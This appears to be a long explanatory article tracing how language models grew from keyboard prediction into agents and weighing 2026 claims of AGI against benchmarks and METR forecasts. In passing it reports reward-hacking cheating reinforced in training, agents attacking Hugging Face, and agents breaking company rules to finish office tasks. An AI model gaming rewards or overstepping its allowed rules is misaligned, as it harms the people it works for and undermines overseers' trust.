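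That is enough to justify preparing for more general systems, but not for a rule that takes effect once a system counts as AGI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI. Lawmakers can avoid the term by setting a limit on the computation used in training, as Sanders and Casar do in their bill, though developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. They could also set limits on particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a pathogen, which testers can check without first defining general intelligence.

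## How did text prediction become a route to general ability?

Testers can infer very little about a system's abilities from the task it was first trained on, so they have to check those abilities directly. The language models that some people now call AGI were first trained to predict the next word, like the autocomplete on a phone, but they learn from far more text and can take far more of it into account at once. Developers have also added several other kinds of training, mostly since 2019.

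### Counting word pairs

Many phone keyboards have predicted text using little more than counts of short runs of words, stored in "n-gram" models. Chen, Suresh and colleagues explain in *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) that a key press should produce a visible result within about 20 milliseconds, so keyboards typically used n-gram models no larger than ten megabytes.

The simplest version of text prediction looks at only the previous word. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives counts from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-advice program in Berkeley, California. "Want" occurs 927 times in these sentences. Dividing the number of times another word follows "want" by 927 gives the probability that this word comes next.

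| Next word | Times it follows "want" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| to | 608 | 65.6% |
| Chinese | 6 | 0.6% |
| lunch | 5 | 0.5% |
| spend | 1 | 0.1% |

A keyboard trained on these sentences would suggest "to" after "want", whatever the user was writing about. Counting longer runs of words helps, but only when those runs appear often enough. A person might finish "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" with "blue" or "clear", but even the whole web contains too few copies of most sentences that long to count what comes next.

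### Predicting from everything that came before

A large language model replaces the table of counts with a neural network. It works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Training tends to give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. For example, "hard" and "difficult" both appear near "decision" and "steep hill", so what the network learns about one partly carries over to the other. The network can therefore make a sensible prediction even after a sentence nobody has written before.

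During training, the network reads real text and gives a probability, *p*, to each token that actually comes next. The aim is to minimise this average, which Jurafsky and Martin call the loss:

Loss = (1/T) × Σ −log *p*(next token, given all earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them. With natural logarithms, a token the network gave a 99% chance adds 0.01 to the sum, while one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. A training program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this for trillions of tokens.

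The keyboard's table solves the same problem under a tighter restriction, since it uses only one previous word. Under that restriction, the probabilities calculated from the counts give the lowest possible loss on the restaurant sentences.

In the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2", the word "is" alone gives almost no clue to the ending, but all the earlier words together make it much easier to predict. To predict it reliably, a model must have either learned some arithmetic or memorised the answer. This sentence is common enough to memorise, but "The square root of 5,776 is 76" probably isn't. Another of the textbook's examples ends with the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own*, and predicting that name requires knowledge of books. The network isn't taught arithmetic or literature directly, but learning some of each reduces its loss.

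### From predicting text to following instructions

The first big change was scale. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that can relate each token to any earlier one and trains efficiently on many chips at once. The largest network that Chen and colleagues trained for a keyboard had about 3.4 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion, about 120,000 times as many, and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2022 finding that developers should increase parameters and data about equally, so with a hundred times as much computation they should train a network about ten times as large on about ten times as much text. Scale gave models broad knowledge because the text covered nearly every subject that people write about online.

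In 2019 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model could attempt a task described in a prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. Before that, anyone who wanted a program to sort film reviews into good and bad usually had to label many reviews and train a classifier on them, then start again for the next task. With a prompt, they could type a review followed by "The sentiment is" and see whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. The model was still predicting the next word, but the user now chose the task, and this change did more than any other step to turn a specialised predictor into a general system.

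OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 often performed better when the prompt included a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so whatever the model picks up is lost when the conversation ends. The examples may also teach the model less than they appear to, since even examples with wrong answers can help. They seem mainly to show the model what kind of task and format the user wants.

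A model that only continues text can fail to follow instructions. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request about gravity. This was a reasonable prediction, because a page with one such request may well contain another. Instruction tuning, which became prominent in 2022, corrects this by training the model further on many thousands of instructions with suitable responses. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but only those in the response. It also seems to learn to follow instructions unlike those in the training set.

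Training on human preferences became common at about the same time, and OpenAI used both methods for ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, then makes responses like the preferred one more likely. This teaches a model what to avoid as well as what to imitate. The preferred response isn't always good. In one published example, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie. The preferred answer is that Americans call all bottled foods smoothies, which is false, and the rejected answer is "Yes".

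### From answering to acting

The next step was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It became prominent in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. In a typical problem, a man feeds the birds one cup of seed a day from December to February, and the model has to work out how much seed he needs. It gets a reward if it answers 90 cups. Researchers had found in 2022 that models do better on such problems when they write out the intermediate steps, and this training makes them do so by default.

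When answers can be checked, a model can also go beyond imitating people, because a method that works earns the reward even if nobody has written it down. Bad methods can earn it too, such as the cheating that OpenAI's training reinforced before the Hugging Face attack.

Jurafsky and Martin write that when a model answers a question, "it's all just predicting tokens". This accurately describes how the model produces its output, one token at a time, but leaves out the purpose of later training. After reinforcement learning, a model gives high probability to tokens that tended to earn rewards, which may be quite different from the tokens most likely to come next on a web page.

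Developers were already connecting models to other software by then, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in March 2023. Tool use needs little new engineering. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This gives the model up-to-date information, reliable arithmetic and a way to affect things outside the conversation.

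A model becomes an agent when software runs this process in a loop. In ReAct, a design that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes down its reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and repeats until it finishes. In one example, the model had to find what device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was made for. It searched for the remote and learned that the program was called Front Row. Its search for "Front Row" failed, so it tried "Front Row (software)" from a list of similar titles and found that the keyboard's function keys would also work. The loop lets a model recover from a failed step and carry out tasks that can't be fully planned in advance.

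### Does prediction produce understanding?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes the strongest claims for text prediction. He tells Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word well requires knowing a great deal about the world as well as grammar. Musser notes that people are different, because brain damage can take away someone's language but leave them able to play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't cleanly separate language from reasoning, and can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

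In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasised in-context learning most. Engineers chose in advance which tasks earlier systems would do, even when there were several, but a language model can attempt any task a user can describe. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus called their argument an "epic act of goal-post shifting". He objected mainly to the label "AGI".

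In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance), Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that language models don't understand anything. They cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of understanding and showed that models had relied on those clues to score well. They also argue that language pairs form, such as marks on a page, with meaning, but the training data contain only form. In their view, people see meaning in the output because they automatically imagine a speaker with something to say.

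The experimental argument was good against the models of the time, but it has to be made again for each new model. The theoretical argument depends on defining meaning, as Bender (2024) does, as a relationship between linguistic form and something outside language. On that definition, a model trained only on text has no access to meaning, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, maintains that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". He sees no basis for saying that understanding is missing if no test could reveal its absence. Bender and Agüera y Arcas could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it understands.

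The premise that models learn only from form is also less true than it was in 2021. Many now learn from images and sound, and reinforcement learning can reward a model for writing a program that runs correctly, a signal that comes from running the program rather than from human writing.

The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball. This is hard to accept as a description of how accurate models are, since a toy that gives random answers can't solve the birdseed problem. It makes more sense as a point about the first stage of training, which favours likely text whether or not it is true. Training on checkable answers was designed to favour correct ones.

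### Experiments inside the models

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a network to investigate whether a model works an answer out or just recalls it, though they can't settle what "understanding" should mean. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

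The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The copy suggested that the model did identify Texas as an intermediate step. To check this in the original model, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", the capital of California.

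This is stronger evidence than finding that some features are active whenever Texas is relevant. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing models, explains that an internal pattern can accompany an answer without helping to produce it. Researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes as predicted. The paper also warns that a single type of intervention is weak evidence, because the result might be a side effect. Lindsey and colleagues tried several types. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals.

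Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" before it began the next line, and changing those features affected how the line ended. A system that produces one word at a time can therefore still prepare for a word several steps ahead. The researchers also found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that some of its concepts aren't specific to one language, which would help it use what it learned in English when it works in French.

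These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found planned words in about half the poems. Even in the Dallas example, a memorised shortcut operated alongside the two-step reasoning. Researchers also use words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" for different things, which makes results hard to compare, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026).

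Other experiments have found that a model can predict well without the knowledge its predictions seem to depend on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already learned something like Newton's laws. Its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied made no sense and varied with the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was still unclear.

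Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their models tended to track which moves were legal next, which is all that prediction requires, rather than the whole board. The planet model learned only from coordinates, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from text that includes physics textbooks. But it does show that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying explanation. The Dallas experiment shows that learning to predict sometimes does lead a network to use real intermediate steps.

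Whether a system understands what it is doing or relies on shortcuts matters for judging danger mainly because a system that relies on shortcuts may fail in unfamiliar situations. A system without understanding could still do harm, for example by using a stolen password.

### The cost of learning from text

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much the models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason better.

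A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to get through Llama 3.1's training text, assuming a token is about three-quarters of a word. Needing that much text is a poor result by François Chollet's standard of learning efficiency. In-context learning needs much less data, sometimes only a few examples, but its effects don't last.

Bach's objection gives good reason to doubt that these models learn as people do, and to expect trouble in fields with little text. It is less reassuring about what the finished models can do, because a developer pays for the main training only once and every copy then has the resulting abilities.

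### The same task in a harmless product

Phone keyboards have adopted some of the same technology. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) describes a neural network in Google's keyboard app that predicts the next word from a dictionary of 9,502 words. Apple (2023) gave the iPhone's autocorrect a transformer language model. Someone who knew only that a system was a transformer trained to predict words couldn't tell whether it corrected spelling or ran an agent. They would also need to know its size, its training data, how its developers had trained it afterwards and what they had connected it to.

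People who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" are right about its origins, but those origins don't make it harmless. Autocorrect is safe because its model is small enough to run on a phone and can only change or suggest words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig contrast language models with screwdrivers, whose purposes come entirely from the people who make and use them. They find it harder to call a language model a mere tool, because it has skills its programmers didn't foresee and can write its own prompts.

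## Do the models of 2026 already count as AGI?

Whether the leading models of 2026 count as AGI depends on the definition. They qualify under definitions that require only breadth, or the competence of one ordinary person. If a system must match skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, they mostly don't qualify, or nobody has run the tests needed to tell.

### Two claims without a definition

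OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Before the launch, he had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and he admitted that this hadn't happened.

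Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", as Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, so Huang has a commercial interest in the answer. He had said much the same in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an unusual test: whether an AI could start a technology business and build it into a company worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Like the profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft once used, this test measures money, which is weak evidence of the range of things a system can do.

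AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test in September. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

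### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, tried to supply the missing standard. It compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, when Alan Turing described an "imitation game" in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The Society found that the field has no generally accepted test, and that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed abilities.

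Even for the imitation game, AGI Society relies on results from earlier GPT models. In an experiment reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. Astra would very probably pass too. The comparison also relies on older models for the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it.

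Some of the other proposed tests, such as the coffee test, require a body, so failing them hardly counts against Astra under most definitions of AGI. The employment test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, is harder to dismiss because it tests whether a machine could do the jobs that people are paid to do. Benchmarks measure that ability only in part.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
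|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Write software and administer systems with typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer specialised academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office tasks that involve several programs | 41.4% |

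These are mostly OpenAI's own figures. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its index of general ability, the same score as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents. The equal score makes it harder to argue that Astra in particular began a new era, though an average can hide a big advance in one ability.

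### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The best evidence for such an advance is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Each environment is a simple, unfamiliar turn-based game. The agent has to explore and understand the game before it can decide what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games draw only on very basic concepts, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help much. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, the leading models scored 0.26%.

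One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a separate trial of this game in which Astra could run code. Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and then checked its predictions against what it saw.

To get a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With its better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to use fewer actions than AI, even an AI that could finish the games.

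ARC Prize gives the human score as 100%, meaning that some people can solve each game, though many individuals can't. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, two of the 12 people who tried one game cleared all its levels, and nine of 13 cleared another. The baseline leaves out anyone who got stuck on a level, so Astra was compared with the people who succeeded.

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. It scored 62.7% in the standard one, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write between steps. With the "Provider Adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of a long session, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost less.

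The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains.

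Both scores are legitimate. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions the human testers had. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra couldn't do.

Newer models have caught up with Astra or passed it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These are probably adapter scores, since the list gives GPT-6's adapter score. Many smaller or cheaper models score far lower. An October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% on this one.

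ARC Prize said at the launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it still holds that view. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike running a school or settling a dispute between neighbours, so a system could excel at the games without being able to do such things. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

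### Famous proofs and unfinished office work

In mathematics, AI has now done things that no human had. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method.

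A more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released found the proof, as AGI Society notes, and Astra helped to put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI can't count the abilities of its other models towards a claim that Astra is AGI.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the proof. Forecasters had expected one in about 2035, according to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes several other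 results from the same ten days, including conjectures that a 16-year-old solved with AI on a laptop. It adds that people still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and have to make sense of the results.

How much this shows about generality is debatable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks it shows a great deal. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that the Riemann proof was harder than the intellectual work in nearly every other field, so AI must be held back elsewhere by missing knowledge and context rather than a lack of "raw intelligence". Yudkowsky drew a narrower conclusion. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That seems the safer inference, because a computer can check every line of a proof, and few jobs allow similar checks.

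Elon Musk also took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself everywhere, and that robots can't match an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. LeCun's examples are also mostly physical tasks, so they are weak evidence against a claim about cognitive work.

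Office tasks are better evidence because they don't require a body. In AutomationBench, the software company Zapier sets up a small simulated company and gives the agent requests like those an operations employee might get. The agent has to work across customer records, inboxes, calendars and other programs. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, only the final state of the company's data counts, not whether the agent reports success. Astra scored 41.4%, so it failed more often than it succeeded. However, Zapier deliberately looked for workflows that are difficult to set up, and comparing Astra with an office worker would require people's results on the same tasks.

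Newer models do better, but unevenly. Zapier's best listed results include 65% on finance tasks, by Gemini 4 Neon, and only 43% on human resources tasks, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version and reports the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any of the company's rules. The leaders scored just under 49% in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Gemini 4 Neon has since reached 79.3% (Artificial Analysis, *AutomationBench-AA*). These figures can't be compared with Astra's 41.4% because the scoring is different.

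In this version, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 94% of the objectives but scored 77.8%, so most of the marks it lost were for breaking rules while completing objectives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the same weakness in a much more serious form.

Results on longer tasks are also mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra spent about 40 minutes on each OSWorld 2.0 task, roughly half as long as Sol, but still failed more than a quarter of them. The Remote Labor Index measures how many remote-work projects an AI can complete from start to finish. The best model completed 2.5% when the index came out. Claude Fable 5, which is older than Astra, completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is very fast progress, but more than four-fifths of the projects were still unfinished or not good enough.

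OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so economic evidence should matter most for OpenAI. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch did not include one of the company's own benchmarks of such work.

### The case that AGI is already here

The most careful argument for "yes" appeared in a *Nature* comment early in 2026, months before Astra. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his University of California San Diego colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks compare language models with individual people, because individual people are the standard example of general intelligence.

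Their argument, as Johnson summarises it, begins with what general intelligence doesn't require. It needn't be perfect or cover every task, since no person manages either. It needn't work like a human mind or surpass one. They don't think it needs a body, because nobody thought less of Stephen Hawking's intelligence when he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor do they think that inventing facts rules models out, since people have false memories.

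They then sort the evidence into three tiers: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans ever achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two. The Riemann proof now looks like a step into the third, at least in mathematics, though a mathematician guided the early work.

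The argument exposes double standards well. People do expect things of a machine, such as never making a mistake, that they would never expect of a colleague. Forrester similarly complains that critics keep moving the bar for AGI towards superintelligence.

The argument by Chen and his co-authors is weaker on the kind of gaps the models have. Every person lacks most skills, but nearly every adult can pick up a new one over several months and keep it. Today's models are closer to someone who couldn't learn Portuguese and still know it next year than to someone who just hasn't learned it. But people with severe amnesia still count as generally intelligent, so Chen and his co-authors can reasonably stand by their answer.

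An article in Tech Policy Press objects on other grounds to calling these models AGI, arguing that this judges intelligence only by outward behaviour. Its author prefers to define intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. If that's right, the models may not be intelligent at all, but they could still do everything they can do now, including the dangerous things.

### What the models still lack

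Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has named continual learning, memory and consistency among the missing pieces. Continual learning means gaining knowledge or skills from experience after training, and keeping them. A new employee, for example, learns over a few months which forms matter and whom to ask. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release unless its developers retrain it, so everything it has learned about the office has to fit into its notes and the text it is working from.

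Brockman thinks this may not matter. He told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the model's parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system learns and adapts. Having the model write things down has worked far better than he would have expected two years earlier.

But Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes, which suggests that notes are an imperfect substitute for memory, even over a single game. The adapter isn't continual learning either, since it carries reasoning through only one session and the model learns nothing lasting from it.

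The writer Benjamin Todd gives a longer list of weaknesses in *Do we already have AGI?* He wrote it before Astra, when people online were calling GPT-5.3 and Claude Code AGI. He thought almost anyone was better than the models at running a project that lasts several days, dealing with people who try to cheat them, learning from more than about a week's experience, and knowing how confident to be.

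Some of his list has dated quickly. He wrote that the leading models couldn't beat a children's Pokémon game, but OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten Pokémon FireRed using only what it could see on the screen. He also wrote that models often fail at simple web navigation, which is much less true of Astra. His points about memory and long projects have held up better.

Walsh is confident that people will find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, but such failures wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI, because a system can fail at a few childish tasks and still match adults at most work. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to test Astra's claim against. That is as much a reason to reject a confident denial that Astra is AGI as it is to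 reject Brockman's announcement.

Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a prize-worthy book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester objects that several of them look more like tests of superintelligence, which is fair, since hardly any human could do eight. But the test does have a clear pass mark, which neither Brockman nor Huang offered.

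### The verdict by definition

Todd reviewed the most prominent definitions of AGI and concluded that the models of early 2026 met none of them. He rejects the argument that the models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. Some of their shortcomings seem to him to reflect a lack of skill, and he argues that AGI doesn't exist yet if it still depends on software nobody has built.

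He also wants to keep the bar at human level because an AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive. One that could do almost everything people do could act more like a new workforce, and might take over AI research itself. He reasonably worries that calling today's models AGI suggests the big change has already happened and wasn't so dramatic.

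The verdicts below take in Astra and later models where evidence exists.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict | Evidence, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempt a wide range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, since 2023 | Requires no particular level of skill |
| Has the flexible competence of an individual person (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) | Yes | Conversation and expert-level problem solving |
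| Matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | No in early 2026; open since Astra | Missing: an agreed list of tasks and a pass mark |
| At least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (Geoffrey Hinton) | No | Weak on long projects and lasting memory |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No | Low scores on office tasks and remote projects; missing: results for whole jobs |
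| Learns any skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Beats the human baseline in games; missing: tests of open-ended skills |
| Scores 100% across ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No for GPT-5, at 57% | Missing: scores for the models of 2026 |
| Compares well with people in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | None possible yet | Missing: a pass mark, and tests for several faculties |
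| Succeeds across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | None possible | Nobody can calculate the score exactly |
| Completes eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not shown | Missing: a full set of results |

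## How soon could AI match people across nearly all cognitive work?

Some company leaders and well-informed forecasters expect AI to match people across nearly all cognitive work between 2027 and 2029. The evidence is consistent with those dates but doesn't establish them, because nobody measures progress across all cognitive work. The best measurements cover software and AI research, where models are improving fastest. Sceptics mainly argue that progress in those fields won't carry over quickly to less structured work.

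### How METR times tasks

The most influential measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, proposed it because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, so a task's length is a reasonable guide to how hard they will find it.

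METR pays people with relevant expertise to do each task, and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR treats the task as two hours long. When models attempted the same tasks, the leading ones of early 2025 almost always succeeded at those that take people under four minutes, but less than a tenth of the time at those that take over four hours.

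METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the late-2025 model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but that the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only 27 minutes. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.6, so the model would still complete about 40% of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

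The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model runs. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

In November 2026 METR published results on new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, whereas it doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

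### From a day's work to a year's

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, the time until it reaches a target length *T*, in hours, is:

Months = 3.6 × log₂(T / 27)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away, or 9 to 10 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. On this trend, models would complete half of month-long tasks by September 2027 and half of year-long tasks by October 2028.

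METR's Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that a model with a 167-hour horizon matters mainly because it could speed up AI research. She stressed that the dates come only from extending the trend on METR's own tasks, without accounting for real-world factors or changes in how fast computing power grows.

The trend has survived statistical checks fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the present pace that shifts the dates by only about four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

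Some past doublings were easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with length. Progress from two to 30 minutes therefore looked more impressive than it was. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this effect can't explain the recent pace.

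A more practical problem is the 50% success rate. Few managers would give a month's project to somebody who fails half the time, unless they could easily check the result. If the gap between the task lengths AI can handle at 50% and 80% success stays as wide as it was for Opus 4.5, reaching 80% on month-long projects would take another 3.4 doublings, or about a year.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences, most of which METR itself had pointed out. They include automatic scoring, no other agents to work with or against, and few penalties for mistakes along the way. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since some employers have long tasks with checkable answers, but the warning is fair for jobs in which somebody first has to work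 out what the task is.

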